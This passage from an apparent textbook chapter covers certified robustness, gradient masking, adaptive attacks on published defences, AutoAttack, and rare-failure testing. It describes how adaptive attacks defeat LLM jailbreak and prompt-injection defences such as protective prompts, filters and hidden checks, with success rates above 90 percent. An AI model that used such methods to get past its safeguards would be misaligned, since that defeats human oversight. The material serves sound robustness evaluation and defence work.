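A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an input alters the model's prediction. An attack looks for one harmful change, while a certificate depends on a calculation that covers every permitted change at once. For any input,

loss under the attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified upper bound on the loss

An attack uses one of the changes available to the adversary, and the worst available change is at least as harmful. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate, cannot exceed the true robust accuracy.

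Even for a small network, an attack can miss a change that alters the prediction. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after a 200-step attack from ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

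### Pushing a box through a network

Gowal and colleagues compute certificates by tracking the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. A layer computes weighted sums Wx + b. If every input coordinate lies within its own radius r of a centre μ, the outputs lie within r′ of μ′:

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval.

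Suppose an input has coordinates x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.15, and the adversary may change each by up to 0.1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂. The network predicts "pedestrian" if the first output is larger.

| Quantity | Value at the input | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Second neuron | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
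| First minus second | 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.50 |

The difference always equals 2x₂, so it stays positive and no permitted change can flip the prediction. The method cannot certify this because its computed interval includes negative values. The interval's lower end combines the first neuron's lowest value, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the second neuron's highest, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and these cannot both hold. The overestimate multiplies with depth. In a stack of ten such layers whose neurons all stay positive, the true range becomes 32 times as wide, while the computed intervals become 1,024 times as wide.

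### Training that keeps the box narrow

A different network could compute 2x₂ in a single neuron. It would make the same predictions, and its interval would be exact. Training can push a network towards weights of this kind by minimising

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × loss on the worst-case scores

The worst-case scores use the lower bound for the true label and the upper bound for every other label. Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly reduce κ to 1/2 and raise ε to its target. The gradual increase in ε proved necessary. On a small digit network, each pass through the data took 3.5 seconds with this method, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven attack steps.

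The interval bounds became surprisingly tight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they gave an upper limit of 68.4% on the worst-case error rate, and a solver that needed far more computation could lower that limit only to 68.0%. At ε = 2/255, the two limits were 55.9% and 50.0%.

Networks trained with tighter bounds have usually done worse than those trained with loose interval bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoother training problem that interval bounds create. However, interval bounds greatly reduce ordinary accuracy, because the network has to avoid useful combinations of weights that would widen the intervals.

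### Exact verification

An exact verifier removes the slack by treating the two states of each ReLU separately: on, when it passes its input through, and off, when it gives zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and its worst input is easy to find. In the example, both neurons stay on throughout the box, so a single calculation gives the true minimum of 0.10 and certifies the prediction. With 50 neurons that could be on or off, there may be more than 10^15 combinations of states to check.

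Modern verifiers split the cases one neuron at a time and discard any group that a quickly computed bound proves safe. But the problem is NP-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image.

Adversarially trained networks are especially hard to verify. One that De Palma trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 classified 73.3% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. Its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures. A network with the same architecture, trained for certification, had slightly lower accuracy under attack (70.7%) but much higher certified accuracy (64.4%), which leaves a much narrower range for its true robust accuracy.

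### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

The best recent training methods minimise a mixture of the loss under attack and the interval bound. The mixture is not an upper bound, so a verifier has to check the finished network. De Palma also makes the network imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher". Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead train the network to assign an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher assigns to the original image.

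The table shows Melis and colleagues' results, except for the last row, which is De Palma's. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Dataset and limit | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Teacher, unaltered images | Teacher, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 88.7% | 72.4% |
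| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 73.6% | 42.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 46.8% | 33.2% |
| ImageNet at 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% | 40.3% | 25.3% |

Certification barely reduces ordinary accuracy on digits, but it reduces it by 20 points on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The highest certified accuracy at that limit in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.4%, from SortNet, a specialised network whose outputs cannot change faster than its inputs.

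The top leaderboard model scores 75% under AutoAttack at the same ε, but that comparison exaggerates how much accuracy is lost through certification. The leaderboard model is a much larger network trained on more data, while the teacher, which has the same seven-layer design as the certified network, reached only 42%. Certified training has so far gained less from scale. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends networks with a limited rate of change to a billion parameters. With further enlargement and extra data, ordinary accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell.

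### Voting over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certifies predictions without tracing a network's layers. The method classifies many copies of an input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this vote rather than to the network itself.

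Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets label A, and suppose an adversary moves the input by a straight-line distance s. Copies in the direction of the move become more common, and those on the opposite side become rarer. The certificate must hold for the worst network with this p, which gives label A to exactly those copies that the move makes rarest. These copies all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move.

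Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. For A to have probability p before the move, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the input. After the move it is closer by s, so the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

This stays above one half until the input reaches the boundary. The certified radius is therefore

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p of at least 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. A move of 1.0 would leave A with at least 63% of the vote. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for any size or design. No one can prove a larger radius from p alone, because A would lose its majority just beyond this radius if the network had that flat boundary.

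In practice, p is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit for p. If about 99.1% of these 100,000 copies get that label, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p might be slightly below 1, which caps the radius at 1.91 for σ = 0.5. With 1,000 copies, the cap is 1.23.

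Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. A prediction from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds.

The network must also learn to classify noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and 19% at 2.0. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at 1.5 and 24.8% at 2.0. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), methods that first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model still lead on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long as the alternative it proposes.

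### Why many dimensions are a problem

A radius of 1.16 is not directly comparable to ε = 8/255, because the radius limits straight-line distance, while ε limits the change to each colour value. To cover every change of up to ε per value, the radius must be at least ε√d, where d is the number of values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). A radius of 1.16 therefore covers changes of up to 5.3/255 per value on CIFAR-10. On a standard ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values, that limit falls below 1/255.

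Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. If a photograph has twice the width and height, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the radius can both double. The limit per value stays the same. Switching to another kind of noise helps little. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a wide class of noise distributions, the certifiable change per value shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

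### Certificates for language models

Smoothing has also been applied to large language models, where the adversary can usually change only a limited number of words or characters. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) protect Llama-3 against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to produce content it should refuse. They make many copies of the prompt, delete random parts of the user's text in each while leaving the fixed parts intact, and combine the results.

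Suppose each copy keeps 10 of 100 words and an attacker changes 5. About 58% of copies contain none of the changed words, so the attack can affect at most 42% of the vote. A decision with more than 92% support is therefore guaranteed to keep its majority. If the attacker changes 20 words, only about 10% of copies contain none of them, and even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

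Models normally perform poorly when so many words are missing, so Cheng and colleagues train theirs on incomplete text. The success rate of gradient-guided attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks and is not a certified limit.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence by Robey and colleagues, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it might not hold for a new kind of attack that follows a different pattern. *Certified Multi-Turn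 Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to extend certificates to whole conversations.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. The first section's useless classifier, which always answers "positive", would have a certificate for every input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that researchers can leave incorrect predictions out of their count of certified ones because they have the test labels, which are not available to a deployed system. An attacked input can also have a certificate for the wrong label, and *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes how to construct such inputs.

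If the attacker is limited to ε, a certificate of radius ε on the received input is still useful. The original input lies within that radius, so the model would have given it the same label, and the attack cannot have caused any error. An attacker who moved the input further than ε could have caused an error. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by revealing where not to search, and they recommend showing them only to trusted users.

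Changes outside the certified set need separate proofs. For example, rotating a photograph slightly can alter thousands of colour values by large amounts. A network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) has a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 for straight-line distances up to 36/255, but its accuracy falls to 21.0% under an attack that may change every value by up to 8/255. Some researchers certify predictions against other kinds of change. *CertMask* (2025), for instance, covers square patches that take up 1–3% of a photograph.

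Certified accuracy also describes only the tested inputs. Each new input needs its own certificate, and 110 seconds is too long to compute one in a moving car. The share of inputs that a system can certify may also fall if conditions change.

### Are the certified sets worth the lost accuracy?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that certificates end the cycle in which each new defence lasts only until someone finds a better attack. They regard robustness to tiny changes as a minimum requirement, since a model that fails on invisible changes will also fail under any broader definition of "looks the same". No one has managed to write down such a definition, whereas a distance limit is easy to state and check.

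They also argue that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. If inputs with different labels always lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify. This result does not provide a way to learn such a classifier. The condition also may not hold for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, since some images no longer fitted their labels after an attack.

Critics object that real attackers do not respect distance limits. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this objection and the opposite one, that few attackers can control every pixel. Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater" if users mistake a narrow guarantee for general protection and drop other safeguards. For photographs, the critics currently have the better case, because a network that misclassifies 46% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images is of little use even with a firm guarantee.

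The case for certificates is stronger when ε describes a known physical error. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) simulates a robot that chooses among 11 headings to avoid another moving agent. A network estimates the value of each heading from the positions and speeds of both. The robot's sensors may be wrong by up to ε, which can differ between measurements, so the algorithm computes a lower bound on each heading's value over all states within that error. The robot takes the heading with the highest bound.

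Exact verification would be too slow to run in real time, but bounds similar to intervals need less computation and can do so on small networks. Collisions became rarer as the researchers raised ε, both with random sensor noise and under attack. The bounds apply to the network's estimates, so they cannot correct the network if it misjudges the value of a heading even with perfect sensors. But an engineer can measure a sensor's error and set ε accordingly, while no comparable measurement determines the right ε for a photograph.

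## Why surviving an attack does not prove a model robust

Certificates are still weak for large networks, so most published robustness figures come from attacks, which give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues argued in 2018 that true robust accuracy can be so far below the published figure that the figure is almost meaningless, and that the usual way of developing defences tends to widen this gap.

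### What an attack measures

For a large network, nobody can compute the local adversarial risk L(θ), which averages the highest loss within ε of each input. Researchers instead choose an attack a, which turns each input x into an altered input a(x), and report

L̂(θ, a) = E_P[ℓ(f(a(x); θ), y)]

Uesato and colleagues call this the surrogate adversarial risk. It replaces the worst adversary with a particular one, whereas a surrogate loss replaces the loss. They call the difference between the two risks the model's obscurity to the attack:

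obscurity(θ, a) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, a)

Obscurity is never negative, because no attack can do more damage than the worst permitted change. Under zero-one loss, it is the share of cases in which a harmful change exists but the attack does not find it. Obscurity can only make L̂ too low, so the model looks better than it is, and attacking a million images instead of a thousand does not reduce this error. Ordinary test error, by contrast, can be too high or too low, depending on the sample, and a larger test set makes it more accurate.

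We cannot compute obscurity exactly, but we can bound it. If accuracy is 75% under one attack and 10% under a stronger one, the obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 65 percentage points. Certificates give an upper bound. De Palma's adversarially trained network had certificates for hardly any images, so its obscurity to AutoAttack could be anything up to about 72 points.

Since L̂ equals L minus the obscurity, a designer can lower the reported risk either by making the model more robust or by making its weaknesses harder to find. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 20%, and the team's attack gives estimates between 25% and 60%. If the team publishes the version with the highest score, it selects the one on which its attack works worst. Training can have the same effect. For example, training on one-step attacks can distort the gradients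 those attacks follow, so the attacks fail although the weaknesses remain.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks, including the one used in projected gradient training, follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Gradient masking occurs when this gradient gives no useful direction even though harmful changes exist.

The earlier linear classifier, with 1,000 weights of 0.01 and a margin of 2, shows how easily this can happen. An adversary with ε = 0.25 can reduce the margin to −0.5. If we add a final step that rounds the score to the nearest 0.01, the predictions and the harmful changes stay practically the same. But the score now changes only in steps of 0.01, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack therefore has no direction to follow and leaves the input unchanged, and the classifier appears perfectly robust in the test.

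Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients. It moves every coordinate up or down in a random pattern, then moves each one the opposite way, and compares the two losses. In the example, a random pattern of 0.25 changes typically moves the score by about 0.08, or eight stairs, so the rounding barely matters. One comparison gives little information about any single coordinate, but averaging 8,192 comparisons, the batch size in their experiments, would give the right direction for about 998 of the 1,000 coordinates. Moving each coordinate by 0.25 in its estimated direction would reduce the margin to about −0.49 and flip the prediction.

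Five defences were re-tested. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a limit of 2 steps per colour value, and on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the image as a JPEG | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 36% | below 1% |
| Cleaning the image with a denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
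| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | below 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% |

PixelDefend adjusts each image to make it more probable according to a model of ordinary images, then classifies the result. The adjustment takes so many steps that the gradient through them vanishes, so its designers judged a gradient attack on the full version impractical. SPSA uses only the final scores, so it could attack the whole system. But it is slow, and the researchers could test only 100 images, using their own version of the adjustment procedure. The exact figure is uncertain, but sampling error cannot explain a fall of 65 points.

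The denoising network had usable gradients. Its designers had tested it with a transfer attack, altering images to fool the undefended classifier and then showing them to the defended one. Such an attack can fail just because the two systems have different weaknesses. An ordinary gradient attack on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%. The defence had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defence they faced.

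Adversarial training was the exception. SPSA did less damage than the gradient attack, and it succeeded where the gradient attack had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this "far from conclusive", but it is evidence that the gradients were not masking many weaknesses.

### Published defences, tested again

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner independently reached the same conclusion in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences without certificates from the 2018 programme of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the model and the defence. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits on the attacker set in each defence's paper.

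"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three causes of gradient masking and a way around each. Some defences contain a step with no gradient, such as rounding. The attacker can run the defence unchanged but compute the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced that step. Other defences make random choices, so each gradient reflects only one of them. The attacker can average over many. In a third group, a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can search over a different set of variables that avoids the chain.

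One of the seven defences encoded each colour value as a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, but the combination was weaker against the new attack than adversarial training alone. They had trained the network on an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The designers of twelve of these defences replied and confirmed the results.

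The new attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. In a defence called k-winners-take-all, each layer of the network passes on only its largest outputs. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps around and its gradient is useless beyond a tiny distance. The designers reported about 50% robust accuracy when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defence ended by taking an exponential and then its logarithm. The two operations cancel out mathematically, but on a computer they make the gradients unstable, and removing them broke the defence.

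A third defence tried to detect attacks by adding noise to the input, assuming that predictions for attacked images are less stable. Its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then altered images until the network's scores resembled those for an ordinary image of another class, and the detector caught none of them.

Tramèr and colleagues had expected the best-tested defence they examined to survive. Its designers had trained a separate detector for each class on attacked images. The designers' own attack tried to raise the score of whichever wrong detector was highest, but raising all the detectors' scores equally would achieve this without changing the prediction. When Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed at one wrong class at a time, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

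Tramèr and colleagues had picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so we cannot infer from the result what share of all defences would fail. But all thirteen had passed peer review, and nearly all the papers included an adaptive attack. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving a known attack is therefore only a basic check.

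### Defences for language models

The same problem returned with large language models. Many developers tested their defences on fixed collections of known attack prompts, or with general-purpose attacks that they had not adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested twelve defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

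| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording in the prompt | 3 | above 95% |
| Further training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| A hidden check that attackers supposedly do not know about | 2 | 95% and 100% |

Nasr and colleagues followed each paper's own test procedure, so the rows do not show which kind of defence is best. Comparing the results with the original claims is more informative. One defence in the second row was originally reported to allow 2% of attacks from a fixed collection to succeed, but 96% of adaptive attacks succeeded against it.

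On a selection of the scenarios, human testers succeeded in all of them, while an automated method succeeded in 69%. More than 500 people took part, and only one had to succeed for a scenario to count, so a typical tester may not have been better than the software. Even so, a defence can pass an automated test and fail once many people try to break it.

These experiments gave the attacker ample computing power and did not measure how much effort a successful attack requires, which matters to a company that runs a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experts and algorithms can still consistently get around the safeguards of the most advanced systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. A filter that stops casual misuse is worth having even if a determined attacker can defeat it. However, it is a mistake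 to present a near-zero success rate for old attacks as evidence about new ones.

### Standard attack suites

If designers cannot be relied on to attack their own defences well, one remedy is to test every defence with the same strong attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It corrects three faults in the usual tests.

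The usual gradient attack uses a fixed step size, and a poorly chosen one can make it stall. AutoAttack starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, each time restarting from the best point found so far.

Another fault is that log loss depends on the scale of a network's scores. With two labels, its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true label. If the true label leads by 10, 1 − p is about 0.00005. Multiplying both scores by ten changes no prediction, but the lead becomes 100 and 1 − p falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which a computer will normally round to zero. AutoAttack therefore also uses a loss based on a ratio of scores:

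(true label's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the true label scores 10 and the other two labels score 6 and 2, the ratio is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 4/8. Multiplying all three scores by ten gives 40/80, so the ratio is unchanged. This invariance to scale made a large difference for one CIFAR-10 network, which classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.7% when AutoAttack's gradient method used log loss, but fell to 41.2% when the method used the ratio instead.

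The third fault was reliance on a single type of attack. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. On the k-winners network, one of the four failed on every image, while a random search, the only one that doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. All four together reduced it to 18.5%.

Croce and Hein applied the suite, with the same settings throughout, to 49 networks that make no random choices. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and the exception differed by only 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, which left it ahead of several later defences whose designers had claimed much higher figures.

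### Defences that mislead the suites

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues soon confirmed that stronger attacks were possible. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. One of these, k-winners, kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under their attack. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many defences that detect and reject attacked inputs.

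*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence that distorts the suite's results more systematically. The defence adds a dummy class for each real class, so a network for ten classes has 20 outputs. Training steers attacked images towards the dummy version of their true class, and the system counts a prediction of "dummy cat" as "cat".

Suppose an image of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog", and the system reports either of the first two as "cat". A standard attack tries to make any other output score higher than "cat". The easiest way is to raise "dummy cat", so the scores may end up as 3, 5 and 2. The attack has then met its objective, but the system still answers "cat". To change the answer, an attacker needs "dog" to score higher than both cat outputs. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both cat scores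 at once, with more weight on the higher one.

| Training method combined with dummy classes | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | New attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| MART, which emphasises misclassified examples | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Consistency training | 57.2% | 31.3% |

The figures are for CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. All three networks looked more robust than Mądry's under AutoAttack, but under the new attack they all scored below the 44% that AutoAttack measured for his. Running AutoAttack for longer would probably not have helped much, because all of its steps optimised the wrong objective.

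To allow for this problem, RobustBench lists the lowest reported accuracy for each model beside its AutoAttack score and flags evaluations that may be unreliable. On CIFAR-100, the method from *MeanSparse* raised the AutoAttack score of an adversarially trained network from 42.67% to 44.78%. An adaptive attack later reduced the modified network's accuracy to 42.25%. The lowest reported accuracy for the original network is 42.66%, so the apparent gain has disappeared.

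Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence requires its own. Researchers are beginning to test that claim with AI agents. On *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark in which agents try to break published image defences, the strongest group of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. Newer models would probably do better. An agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack could cover cases that a fixed suite of attacks misses, but a failed attack still would not prove the defence robust.

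### Does survival count for anything?

Some defences have held up, and adversarial training is the clearest example. Uesato and colleagues could not lower its score with SPSA, AutoAttack lowered it by only three points, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims.

Surviving an attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the attackers are better. Suppose one new defence in ten works, and that every working defence passes every test. If 90% of the broken ones also pass their designers' test, passing raises the chance that a defence works from 10% to only 11%. Surviving an outside attack that exposes 90% of broken defences would raise the chance from 10% to 53%, and surviving a second such attack would raise it to 92%. The second attack adds this much only if it fails for different reasons from the first. AutoAttack's four parts differ in many ways, but dummy classes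 made all four fail because they had the same objective.

By this standard, the evidence for adversarial training is good. Several groups with strong reasons to succeed attacked it over years, using different methods. There is also reason to expect it to hold up, because each training step attacks the network as it currently is, so learning to block a fixed list of attacks does not help. Nasr and colleagues think this is why adversarial training gives real protection while training on collected attacks does not.

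However, surviving an attack supports only the claim that researchers tested. Mądry's network was shown to classify somewhat under half of CIFAR-10 images correctly when no colour value changes by more than 8. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) objects that adversarial training scales poorly, does not carry over to other kinds of change and reduces ordinary accuracy. This is somewhat too harsh, since Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model that also gained resistance to attacks it had not trained on. Each new network still needs its own test, even if others trained with the same method have survived attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work in which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues' version of adversarial training masked gradients at certain settings.

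### What a sound test reports

A robustness figure is meaningless unless it is reported with the permitted changes, the attacker's knowledge and the accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that results are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. Researchers should therefore report the attack's loss, step size, number of steps and number of random starts, and release the code and trained model so that others can run their own attacks.

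The main result should come from an adaptive attack on the whole system, including any filter or cleaning step. Tramèr and colleagues suggest moving results for standard attacks to an appendix. If the defence makes random choices, the attack must average over them. When testers use several attacks, they should count a case as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, because averaging the attacks' success rates makes the model look safer than it is.

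Testers also need evidence that the attack has stopped improving. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used 2019 checklist that asks for this as well as for diverse and adaptive attacks. For the defence with a detector for each class, doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point, which suggests that the attack was close to its limit. Athalye and colleagues list results that suggest masked gradients:

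| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats one with many steps | The longer attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck |
| An attack without access to the model beats one with full access | The gradients are misleading the better-informed attack |
| Random changes succeed where a gradient attack fails | Harmful changes exist, and the gradient does not lead to them |
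| A larger ε does not help the attack | The larger limit permits every change that the smaller one did, and more |
| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the changes | An attacker could replace the image with one of another class |

Plotting accuracy against ε reveals the last two. The result that Mądry and colleagues criticised, 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, would have failed this check. Passing all five checks does not rule out other problems. The dummy classes made attacks optimise for the wrong goal, which can happen even if the gradients are accurate.

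An average can also hide the weakest cases. For *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) took 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all close to the boundary between two classes, and relabelled each as the closest competing class. After adversarial training, they attacked the relabelled images whose false labels the network had learned. Changes of up to 8/255 restored the original label in 91.1% of cases, while a conventional attack on ordinary images succeeded in 36.8%. The relabelled images were chosen to be unusual, and pushing an image back to its true label may be easier than pushing it away, so the 91.1% does not estimate risk in ordinary use. It is still a reason to report the smallest change that makes each case fail, as well as the average at one ε. Finding failures too rare to appear in any test set requires other methods.

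For language models, Nasr and colleagues recommend adding human attackers who know how the defence works. They also checked every successful attack by hand, because the models that usually judge whether an answer is harmful can be fooled too. A report should state how much time and computing power the attackers had, since attackers who rarely succeed in an hour might succeed often in a month.

Authors should present accuracy under attack as an upper limit on robust accuracy and give a certified lower limit where they can. One digit-recognition network in Croce and Hein's study scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, and a verifier had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. No future attack can lower that network's score by more than 0.64 points under the same limit on input changes.

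## Searching for rare, severe failures in agents and language models

Suppose a company tests a model on 10,000 cases drawn at random from the conditions of use and sees no failures. If the failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.03%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. At that rate, ten million uses would still produce about 3,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the company would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

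*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth releasing only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles, and establishing that by random testing takes at least 100 million miles of driving. For 95% confidence, the carmaker would need about 300 million miles without an accident. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those of the tests.

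### Always acceptable, not always best

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, worry most about failures that cannot be undone. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough, because a powerful system could quickly cause irreversible damage. He proposed the narrower goal of building a model that never gives an output its overseer would judge catastrophic. Such a model may often perform less well than it could, as long as its behaviour is always acceptable. This can be much easier than achieving perfection, because many tasks have a safe fallback, such as braking or declining to answer.

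*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that adding a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training loss gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds when conditions change. A catastrophe that has a penalty of 1,000 and occurs once in ten million cases adds only 0.0001 to the average loss, and most training sets would not contain an example of it.

One of Christiano's suggestions was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause catastrophes. Its main weakness, which he also described, is that the search will miss many situations that the world produces. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, searching a thousand times longer reveals only about ten more failures.

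He was more hopeful about failures in which a system uses its abilities to do harm than about ordinary mistakes. He reasoned that a model acquires its abilities by using them in training, so researchers who could read its internal workings might notice the danger before it caused harm.

### Learning from weaker agents

An adversary needs some sign that it is getting closer to a failure, such as the gradient of the loss in image attacks. But when a test reports only "crashed" or "did not crash", and crashes are rare, the adversary gets almost no information.

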